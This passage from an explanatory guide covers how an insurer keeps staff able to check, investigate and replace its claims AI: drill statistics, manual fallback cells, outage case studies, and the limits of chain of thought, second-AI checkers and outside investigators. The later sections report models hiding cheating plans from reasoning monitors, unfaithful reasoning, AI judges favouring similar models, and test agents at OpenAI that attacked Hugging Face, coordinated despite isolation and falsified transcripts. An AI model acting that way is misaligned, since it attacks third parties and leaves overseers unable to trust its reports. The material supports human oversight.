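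A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a score. For a score of nine out of ten, the exact binomial interval runs from 55 percent to almost 100 percent. The interval narrows slowly as the number of drills grows.

| Successful drills | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
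| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

To claim with 95 percent confidence that someone succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, the lead needs to see that person pass 29 drills in a row. Someone with a true success rate of exactly 90 percent would do this with a probability of 0.9^29, or just under 5 percent. Each failure increases the number of drills needed.

| Claim | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
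|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at least 80% of the time | 14 drills | 22 drills | 30 drills |
| Succeeds at least 90% of the time | 29 drills | 46 drills | 61 drills |

Even very good people will often fall short of this standard. Someone who succeeds in 98 percent of drills has only a 56 percent chance of passing 29 in a row.

At one drill a month, 29 drills take almost two and a half years, and by then the vendor will probably have replaced the model. If both experts and a trained reviewer each do one a month, the team reaches 29 in ten months. However, if the two experts are strong, the combined score can be high even when the reviewer fails half the time. The lead can use that score to report how often the team succeeds, provided she also looks at each person's failures.

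Comparing people takes even more tests. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum, took 93 planted images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when most screeners were scoring near the top. For decisions that affect someone's job, specialists recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which would have taken between 357 and 728 images. These numbers depend on how much the screeners differed, so they don't transfer directly to claims handlers, but they are still a good reason not to use drill scores to rank the two experts or set anyone's bonus.

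Drills can show that someone lacks the ability much faster than they can show that someone has it. A person who succeeds 90 percent of the time would pass five or fewer drills out of ten only about once in 600 attempts, so if expert B passes five, the lead can be fairly sure that his success rate is below 90 percent. The lead can also act on a single failure if its cause is plain, such as a login that no longer opens the re-run tool. The lead should therefore use drills mainly to find gaps, and record the number passed and the date in the coverage table instead of a percentage.

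### What a red team leaves behind

A red team can reveal that only expert A can explain a refusal, but that alone doesn't teach anyone else to do it. Drills give people some practice, though an afternoon a month is far less than the two manual days each reviewer gets under the rotation schedule. People also need to hear afterwards what they missed.

The people who prepare the drills may learn the most. For the rehearsals described in *Wheel of Misfortune incident rehearsal for GOV.UK PaaS* (2021), the technical lead of a British government hosting service worked out what could go wrong, how to fix it and whom it would affect, and so had solved the problem before the others saw it. If an insurer hires outsiders to investigate refusals and write up the causes, the outsiders gain the experience and leave with it when the contract ends. Google's training chapter lists experts with compartmentalised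 knowledge among the things to avoid.

The lead can spread the practice by having a different member work out the answers for each drill. That person investigates the chosen claim alone, and an expert checks the findings before the officer gives the claim to someone else. A reviewer who has finished training then reconstructs two claims every two months, one as the preparer and one as the person taking the drill. The same chapter describes a new engineer who asked to work out part of Google Maps herself while her colleagues corrected her. A colleague who had been on call for it for more than five years thought the result was probably better than the talk he would have given.

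Drills become predictable if the same person keeps inventing the scenarios. Drawing them from real decisions helps, but past decisions contain only failures that have already happened, and Facebook's experience suggests that the next failure may be different. Once or twice a year, the engineer should build a case unlike any the team has seen, such as a file with photographs from another policyholder's kitchen. The officer should also stop using claims that people have started to discuss with each other.

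Teams can easily ignore a drill's findings because a failed drill harms no policyholder. In DORA's survey, organisations that acted on what they learned from disaster exercises were 1.4 times more likely to be in the top group for software performance. The best organisations may also have more time for repairs, so this doesn't prove that acting on findings improved their performance. But a team that changes nothing after a drill has used an afternoon and still has the gap the drill exposed.

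After each failure, the lead should assign someone to fix the cause by a set date. The person who failed then repeats the drill with a different but equally difficult claim, because reusing the original would only test memory. The lead removes their entry from the coverage table until they pass. If the same gap appears in three drills, more testing won't help, and the lead should spend the time on training or access instead.

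## Keeping a group that can work without the AI

If the AI stops, the claims team will have to handle 2,000 decisions on the first day, whereas a drill covers only one. A *manual reversion cell* is a small group that stays trained and equipped to do the work without the AI. Few organisations have lost an AI that made most of their decisions, so the best evidence comes from organisations that lost older kinds of software. One of them chose to stop using its software and had nobody ready to take over the work.

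### An accounting team without its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees that also keeps accounts for other companies. Part of the work is tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. These lose value over time, and a Finnish company may record that loss differently in its accounts and its tax return. An accountant must track the difference, because after a few years a mismatch is hard to trace to its source. The firm had a specialised program that calculated the figures and filled in the tax forms.

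In 2015, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people with spreadsheets. The accountants had asked for certain features, but they couldn't list everything the old program did because some of it had happened without their knowledge. People involved in the switch left out what they called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the step that allocated these differences to the assets. Nobody knew the step was necessary, so nobody did it by hand. The researchers say this went on for two years, although one accountant remembered noticing after a year. In a later study of the same firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that clients and the tax agency had begun to ask about balance sheets that didn't match.

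Of the two accountants who did most of this work, one had forgotten parts of the manual method and the other had never learned it. When a director who knew the subject well asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant could trace them to the program's report but could not explain them.

The team recovered in several ways at once. The accountants could still open the old program to look up past clients, so they compared its results with their own and copied its tax form into a spreadsheet to work out the logic. They solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals. The firm also sent them on courses and paid the program's supplier for help with the hardest cases. By mid-2017, their skills were clearly improving. An insurer that rents its AI might not have access to the old system, so it would have only its decision records to learn from.

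The 2018 study covers a single firm and is based on 18 interviews with 16 people, only three of whom had used both systems. The interviewees described events from memory, and nobody tested their skills before or after the switch. Hidden skill loss may also have been easier to discover in this case than it usually is, because accounts have to balance, whereas a wrongly refused claim causes no such mismatch.

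### How the accountants lost the skill

The researchers extended the work to 25 interviews in a later study, published in 2023, and described the skill loss as a set of feedback loops. An accountant can make a tedious task easier by getting better at it, which takes time, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. If the software rarely makes mistakes, she has little reason to pay attention, and her skill fades. The task then becomes harder to do without the software, so she relies on it more.

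Another feedback loop involves the managers. Because the software saves time and the results are good, they see no reason to insist on training, so the accountants lose more of their skill.

The firm had tried to prevent this by appointing one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. Managers encouraged the others to attend outside courses too, but didn't require it. One accountant recalled often not paying attention during the internal sessions, because the program would handle any change in the law. The decision to drop the program meant the firm now needed the key user's expertise, but the key user was unhappy with that decision and left soon afterwards.

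Asatiani and colleagues explain the case by distinguishing between executing a task and controlling it. The firm had the program execute the task and expected the accountants to keep control, which meant knowing the steps the task required and checking the results. But the program also kept up with the law and checked its own output, so the accountants gradually gave up control as well. When the firm later automated parts of the new system, it automated only repetitive steps and gave the accountants written instructions for the whole process.

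The feedback loops are an interpretation of interviews, and only four of the interviewees had experienced the skill loss themselves. The study cannot show how strong each loop is. If this interpretation is right, though, a claims team whose AI works well will find it hard to justify a manual cell, and the lead will have to defend the cell's budget in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

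When the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro lost its computers overnight, it had emergency plans and people who remembered how to work on paper. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, spread through its network on 18 and 19 March 2019. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), Hydro shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers. It refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

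*Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) reports that the entire workforce used pen and paper in the first days after the attack, and that retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return. The article was published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) adds that staff pulled manuals out of filing cabinets, and describes this offline documentation as critical to limiting the damage.

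Four of Hydro's five business areas kept production close to normal, some of them with a lot of extra manual work. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium components for customers such as carmakers and builders, had much more trouble. Insurance Journal (2019) reported the unit's output on 21 March. The later figures come from Hydro (2019) and Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*, *Update on cyber attack March 28* and *Update on cyber attack April 12* (2019).

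| Date | Extruded Solutions overall | Its three extrusion and tubing units | Its Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 50% | – | – |
| 26 March | – | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 27 March | 70–80% | Approaching normal | 20% |
| 28 March | – | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 12 April | 85–90% | – | – |

Paperwork recovered more slowly than production. On 12 April, Hydro was still behind with billing and invoicing, and it had to postpone its first-quarter results. Idaho National Laboratory says employees worked manually for about three weeks and full recovery took more than a year. Hydro put the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner, including 300 to 350 million in the first full week.

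An insurer shouldn't expect to keep 85 percent of its work going this way. The ransomware did not directly affect the systems that control Hydro's machines, so workers could still operate them once they knew what a customer had ordered. At the insurer, the AI makes the decisions, and without it people would have to make all of them.

The insurer can ask retired claims handlers to help during an outage, provided it keeps their telephone numbers and updates them on policy wordings and repair prices. This option will also run out, because in 20 years the insurer's retirees will only ever have approved the AI's letters.

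### The Ukrainian power grid, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Claims Journal (2016) reports that they hit three regional electricity companies within 30 minutes. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university teaching notes, the attackers also wiped workstations and flooded the companies' call centres with fake calls. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within one to six hours.

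E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) likewise describes outages of several hours and rates their effect on the power system as low. But the companies were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later, and the teaching notes say their computer systems took months to recover fully.

Manual work restored the service quickly because closing one breaker can reconnect many customers, whereas a claims handler who spends half an hour on a file helps only one policyholder. The same limit applied at NERL, where staff entering flight plans by hand couldn't keep up with the traffic. A lead should therefore ask how much each manual action achieves before she assumes her team could recover as fast as another organisation did.

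### When the organisation switches off the AI itself

An insurer might also withdraw its AI because the AI has been making mistakes. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often expect human skills to return by themselves once the AI is gone. The paper has no new data on this, and its examples show how little anyone knows about what happens after an AI is removed. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women's applications, but nobody has published an independently verified account of how the tool affected the later work of Amazon's recruiters.

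The aftermath of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag benefit applications as possibly fraudulent. A parliamentary committee found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

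A team that withdraws a faulty AI therefore has old decisions to redo as well as new ones to make. Suppose the insurer discovers that its AI has been misjudging refusals for six weeks. At 200 a day, it has 8,400 old refusals to reconsider. Both experts and three fully trained reviewers could together redo 80 a day, which would take 105 days even if no new claims arrived. If the engineer can use the decision records to show that the error affects only the gradual-leak exclusion, which accounts for 16 refusals a day, 672 files remain, which the same five people could redo in just over eight days.

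### How many claims the cell can decide

The cell's capacity depends on who is free to join it.

| Who decides claims | Claims a day | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 32 | 1.6% |
| Two experts and three trained reviewers | 80 | 4% |
| All eight members | 128 | 6.4% |

The lead shouldn't plan on using all eight people. During an outage, the engineer has to find out what went wrong, the compliance officer has to inform the regulator, and the lead has to run the response. None of the three can judge a leak alone, either. The reviewers will have time because the AI won't be producing letters for them to approve. Realistically, the cell will have two people until the reviewers finish their training, and five after that.

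Even finding the urgent claims could use up most of the cell's day. At one minute each, sorting 2,000 claims takes 33 of the 40 hours that five people have. The claim form should therefore ask how much the damage will cost and whether it is still getting worse. The engineer can write a simple program that sorts claims by these answers and doesn't depend on the AI. Some policyholders will exaggerate, but calling those who report an emergency takes much less time than reading everyone's file.

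### What to decide and what to hold

The lead needs to settle in advance which claims the cell will decide, how it will hold the others safely, and how long it can work this way. Suppose a typical day brings 1,300 claims of up to €200, 20 emergency repairs, five claims above €50,000 and 675 others.

| Class | Claims a day | What happens without the AI | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €200 | 1,300 | A fixed rule pays every claim with a valid policy | About 41 days, or 8 if false claims rise sharply |
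| Emergency repairs | 20 | Phone staff send a plumber, and the cell decides afterwards who pays | As long as the phones and the cell are staffed |
| Above €50,000 | 5 | The insurer holds the claim but pays advances to people in need | Two weeks |
| All others | 675 | The cell decides the 60 most urgent and holds the rest | Ten working days |

Paying every small claim costs €12,000 a day, so the tolerable loss of €500,000 would cover about 41 days. But if people notice that the insurer is paying everyone, and invalid claims rise from 100 to 500 a day, the cost reaches €60,000 a day and the €500,000 lasts just over eight days. The lead should check the number of small claims every morning and be ready to lower the limit.

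The two-hour deadline for emergency repairs also applies at night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people's working time. The cell can't spare that many people, so the insurer should authorise its phone staff to spend up to €500 on a plumber without first deciding whether the policy covers the leak. The cell can decide that the next day.

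Deciding coverage for 20 emergencies takes ten of the cell's 40 hours a day. The other 30 hours are enough for 60 ordinary claims, which leaves 615 waiting. After ten working days, the backlog is 6,150 claims. To keep up with emergencies and ordinary claims by hand, the insurer would need 44 people, 39 more than the cell has.

Suppose the insurer has promised to decide ordinary claims within ten working days, and an outside firm of claims adjusters needs a week to start work. The lead can't wait until the tenth day to admit that the cell won't manage. She should call the firm by the third day, while the adjusters can still help with the oldest claims. That call should depend on the date, as expert A's call to the AI vendor does.

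The insurer should also tell each policyholder whose claim is on hold that it has not refused the claim, and that they should photograph the damage and keep the broken parts. Otherwise, someone may repair a kitchen and throw away the leaking pipe before an expert can judge how long it had been leaking. The engineer should switch off any automatic rule that closes a file when a deadline passes. A policyholder who can't wait, perhaps because the bathroom is unusable, needs a number to call.

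### When people do the work worse than the AI

Some of the AI's work may be beyond any group working without it. For example, the AI might compare the photographs in each claim with every picture the insurer has ever received, and so detect when the same ruined floor appears in three claims. An expert without the AI could still read the file and apply the policy, but would miss this kind of fraud.

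The lead can compare the cost of the additional errors with the cost of waiting. Suppose claims above €50,000 average €80,000, and without the AI, the experts would miss fraud in an additional 2 percent of them. Deciding by hand then costs €1,600 a claim in additional fraud, while holding the claim for two weeks costs about €150 in interest at 5 percent a year. The insurer should wait, but it should pay an advance if a fire has left a family without a home, since the interest doesn't account for the hardship the delay causes them.

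For emergency repairs, the comparison favours a quick human decision. If phone staff wrongly send a plumber on one call in five, at €300 a visit, the mistakes cost an average of €60 a call, while a burst pipe does about €500 of damage an hour.

The lead can get the error rates for this calculation from people's accuracy on their manual days. If the AI improves and the team practises less, she will find more classes of claim that should wait. The cell would then decide fewer claims during an outage, but it would still have to recognise the ones that can't wait and check the AI's decisions before it restarts. NERL made a similar choice when it restricted flights instead of trying to enter every flight plan by hand.

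Stopping can also be dangerous if nobody has prepared for it. Briggs quotes a Hydro executive who warned that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could seriously endanger people. An insurer faces less danger, but its AI may stop between approving a payment and sending the money, or between ordering a plumber and telling the policyholder. The engineer should be able to produce a list of these half-finished cases within the first hour.

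### Setting up and testing the cell

A cell that relies on the insurer's network will be useless in a cyberattack. If the AI vendor has an outage, the cell can still open the claim files, but ransomware could lock those as well. At Hydro, executives had to handwrite warnings not to connect any devices to the network and text photos of the warnings to managers, whose staff had them printed at local shops. The lead should plan for losing the network and the files as well as the AI, since that plan will also work when only the AI is down.

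| What the cell needs | What the lead arranges |
|---|---|
| People | Both experts, the reviewers as they finish training, and three former claims handlers who have agreed to help |
| Instructions and forms | Printed policy wordings, current repair prices and a one-page form for the evidence, the rule, the amount and the name of whoever decided |
| Data | A nightly copy of all policies and open claims on a computer that stays off the network between copies |
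| Contact | Colleagues' phone numbers on paper, and a second phone line in case the first is jammed |
| Authority | A named person on every shift who may declare an outage, and written limits on what each member may pay |
| Exercises | Two full days a year without the AI |

The paper forms also create work after the outage. If the cell decides 80 claims a day for ten days, somebody has to enter 800 forms into the system. At five minutes each, that takes 67 hours. Until all the forms are entered, the insurer won't have complete decision records, and a policyholder who complains may reach someone who can't find the decision.

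Jeffries and colleagues recommend that organisations train people in manual operations and simulate the loss of their systems. The claims team can do this without making policyholders wait. On the day of the exercise, the AI keeps running but the system hides its decisions, and the cell works from the offline copy. At the end of the day, the AI's decisions go out for every claim the cell didn't reach. Two such days a year take ten person-days for a cell of five.

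The lead should count how many claims each person decides, because 16 a day is probably optimistic for people working on paper and answering the phone. If each manages ten, five people can decide 50 claims a day, or 2.5 percent of the total. After the emergencies, that leaves time for only 30 ordinary claims instead of 60.

The next day, the engineer compares everything the AI normally changes in the insurer's databases with what the cell changed or wrote down. The AI might also set the *reserve* for each claim, the money the insurer puts aside to pay it. The experts could decide every claim correctly and still leave the reserves untouched, because nobody on the team knew the AI had been setting them. The Finnish accountants missed their allocations for the same reason.

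## Relying on the AI's own account, a second AI or outsiders

The lead's arrangements take most of the two experts' working time, plus eight days of manual work a month and two days of exercises a year for the cell. Her manager could fairly ask whether the insurer needs these arrangements. The AI can write out its own reasons, a second AI could check the first, and the insurer could hire outside investigators if something went badly wrong.

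### What the AI writes about its own decisions

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this text reliably showed what caused the answer, a reviewer could explain the kitchen refusal just by reading it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' accounts of their reasoning mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for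 newer ones. The method is still useful and resembles what the reviewer did when he took the words "old corrosion" out of the plumber's report.

A developer can also make written reasoning less reliable by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers had earlier produced the same effect on purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga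 and colleagues, 2025), they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to hide the plans while it kept cheating.

An insurer could contribute to the same problem without training anything itself. If its compliance officer keeps sending back refusals whose reasoning mentions corrosion, and the vendor trains the next version on those corrections, the AI may stop mentioning corrosion in its reasoning but keep refusing the same claims.

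Written reasoning is still worth keeping. It was one of the two main sources for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The report examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 came to attack another company. The written reasoning showed that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A log of their actions could not have shown that they recognised this. Investigators can treat an admission like this as fairly good evidence, but they can conclude very little from the absence of one.

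For the kitchen claim, the reviewer can therefore use the reasoning to decide what to test first. If it mentions corrosion, he removes those words and runs the file again; otherwise, he has to look for the cause himself. He may not get to see the raw reasoning, though. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had to negotiate for "privileged access" that included it, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

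### A second AI as the investigator

A second AI can examine far more material than any team. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. METR thinks a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI.

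The insurer has less to read, but a second AI could still help its experts find many more errors. The experts now catch about three wrong refusals a week by redoing 16 randomly chosen refusals a day. Suppose a second AI re-decides all 200 daily refusals, spots half of the ten wrong ones, and mistakenly disputes 5 percent of the other 190. It would flag 14 or 15 refusals a day, about a third of them correctly. If the experts spent half of their 16 checks on flagged refusals and half on random ones, they would catch 12 or 13 wrong refusals a week in the same number of hours.

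Software could also find causes that nobody on the team suspected. The reviewer removed two words because he had a hunch about them, but software could remove each of the 40 sentences in a claim file in turn and run the case five times without it. A computer could do these 200 runs per claim overnight for every disputed refusal.

A second AI might take over much of the manual cell's work. If the first AI's vendor had an outage, another vendor's model could perhaps decide all 2,000 claims a day, while five people can decide 80, so a second AI is probably the better plan for that kind of outage. But ransomware on the insurer's network would stop both models, and a failure at a cloud company hosting both might too. If the insurer had withdrawn the first AI for making mistakes, someone would have to check that the second didn't make the same ones.

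How often AI investigators find the right cause depends heavily on the test. In *OpenRCA* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues asked models to work out where, when and why 335 failures in three business software systems began. The best model, from 2024, solved 11 percent. Models have since become much better at software work, so the score is a poor guide to what they can do now. But even the recent tool for mobile apps put the right cause first only half the time. With a tool like that, somebody on the claims team would still have to choose among its suggestions.

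METR's experience shows what mistakes to expect. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators overlooked some of these errors for a while, partly because the agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When one attacker disguised a malicious step with an innocent description, the analysis agent's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

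METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The investigators also had to consider whether their analyst was honest, because it was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 percent of the attacking agents had been running on. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

### When two AIs make the same mistake

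Asking the same model twice, as METR's investigators did, is a weak check. Using another company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

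Such similarity can bias an AI that judges another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

The lead can't use the 60 percent as the shared part of the common-cause formula, because it describes only questions that both models got wrong. She needs to know how often the second AI errs on claims that the first one got wrong. She can test this by giving it 40 valid claims that the first AI paid and 40 valid claims that the first AI refused. Suppose it refuses two of the first group and 20 of the second. It would then do very well on ordinary claims but miss half of the errors it is meant to catch. Some of the difference would arise because certain claims are hard for anyone, but the lead has to plan for it whatever the reason. The experts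 should also keep checking random refusals, because the second AI won't flag a mistake that it makes too.

### Judging an AI's diagnosis

Suppose the second AI reports that the kitchen claim failed because a photograph was missing. Somebody has to decide whether to believe this, and they can't settle that by reading the report more carefully.

The engineer can check which files the second AI examined, since it may have looked in the wrong folder. If the photograph really was missing, he can put it back and run the claim several times. If the first AI still refuses the claim, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. To design this test, he has to know what result would count against the diagnosis.

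The rest requires an expert. Even if the second AI correctly identifies "old corrosion" as the cause, it may add that the refusal was justified because corrosion takes months to form. That sounds reasonable and may be true of this pipe, but the expert knows that the exclusion covers only leaks the policyholder could have noticed, so she looks for the fixed panel in the photographs. She should make her own decision before she reads the diagnosis, as with any fresh decision.

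METR's investigators checked small samples in a similar way. They chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. They also tested their method of estimating when each action took place against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A claims team could do the same with a few refusals, as long as it has people who can establish the right answer themselves.

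### Investigators from outside

The METR report is also one of the most detailed public accounts of outsiders reconstructing what AI agents did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated during three visits to OpenAI. They worked from the transcripts and from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

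The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them, rather than to steal its answers. The investigators also worked out the sequence of events and how the agents had divided the work.

But the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so the investigators couldn't change one detail and run it again. They also doubted the records, because more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's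 planned remedies would work, because the agreement excluded both questions.

The investigators depended on OpenAI's staff for records and local knowledge. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much broader set of 1,196, and they revised the report substantially as they learned more. Until then they had also thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name. Someone who had worked with these agents every day might have cleared this up quickly.

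METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation on 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, and METR published its report on 26 August. This was quick for such a complicated incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The claims team has only 12 days to stop a repeated error among refusals. An outsider who built the system can be much faster, as NERL's software supplier was once someone called it, but such an outsider is not independent.

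METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report. The investigators also say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

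### Assessors who work inside the company

Outsiders can learn more about a company's systems if they start studying them before an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

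In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports.

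Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence it had left out, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

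OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from the assessors' announcements and from the passages of OpenAI's page quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | May publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
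| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | May not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI may ask both to redact confidential information, and both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo says OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish a list of the access it asked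 for and which requests OpenAI declined.

Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the agreements fall short of that promise.

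These assessors examine models and the companies that develop them, so their reports can help an insurer choose a vendor but won't explain why a claim was refused. To investigate its own refusals, the insurer would have to hire outsiders. Like OpenAI, it would then have to find the records, explain its abbreviations and answer questions. If nobody on its team can trace a refusal, the insurer can't tell the investigators that a file is missing.

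The lead can borrow some of the terms, though. Her contract with an outside firm should let the investigators list every request the insurer turned down and require them to send their complete report to her manager as well as to her. Otherwise, she could decide what they see and who reads their criticism of her team.

### What each of them can take over

The table compares the alternatives with expert A, the team's designated reconstructor.

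| Who or what reconstructs | Speed | Independence | Access | Local context | What it can take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Half an hour to redo a refusal, an afternoon to explain one | Can disagree with the AI, but shares the team's habits | Claim files, logs and re-runs | Knows the policies, the builders and last week's changes | – |
| The AI's own account | Seconds | None | The material the AI received | Only what is in that material | No depth, but it suggests causes to test |
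| A second AI | Minutes to overnight, for every refusal | May share the first AI's mistakes | Whatever the engineer connects it to | Only what someone has written down for it | Most tracing, the search for causes and a first check of every refusal |
| Outside investigators | Days to months | Free of the team's habits, but the insurer controls the records | Whatever the insurer supplies | Whatever the staff explain | Tracing and explaining a large failure, and redoing a backlog |

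Tracing is the easiest depth to hand over because a person can check a sample of the results against the records. A second AI can also do much of the explaining, since a re-run will often confirm or refute the cause it proposes. But the team still needs someone who can judge from the policy and the photographs whether the refusal was justified.

Redoing decisions is harder to delegate. A second AI can re-decide every refused claim to find suspicious refusals, but this doesn't satisfy a policyholder who has a legal right to human intervention. Outside adjusters can redo claims properly if the insurer has kept the original evidence, but they need about a week to start, so they can't help with urgent claims such as a burst pipe.

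The second AI could also weaken the skills the team needs to supervise it. If it is right nine times out of ten, the experts may begin to approve its diagnoses much as the reviewers approve refusal letters. For at least one flagged refusal a day, the lead should hide the diagnosis until the expert has found a cause alone. She should also record how often the expert and the second AI disagree, and which one turns out to be right.
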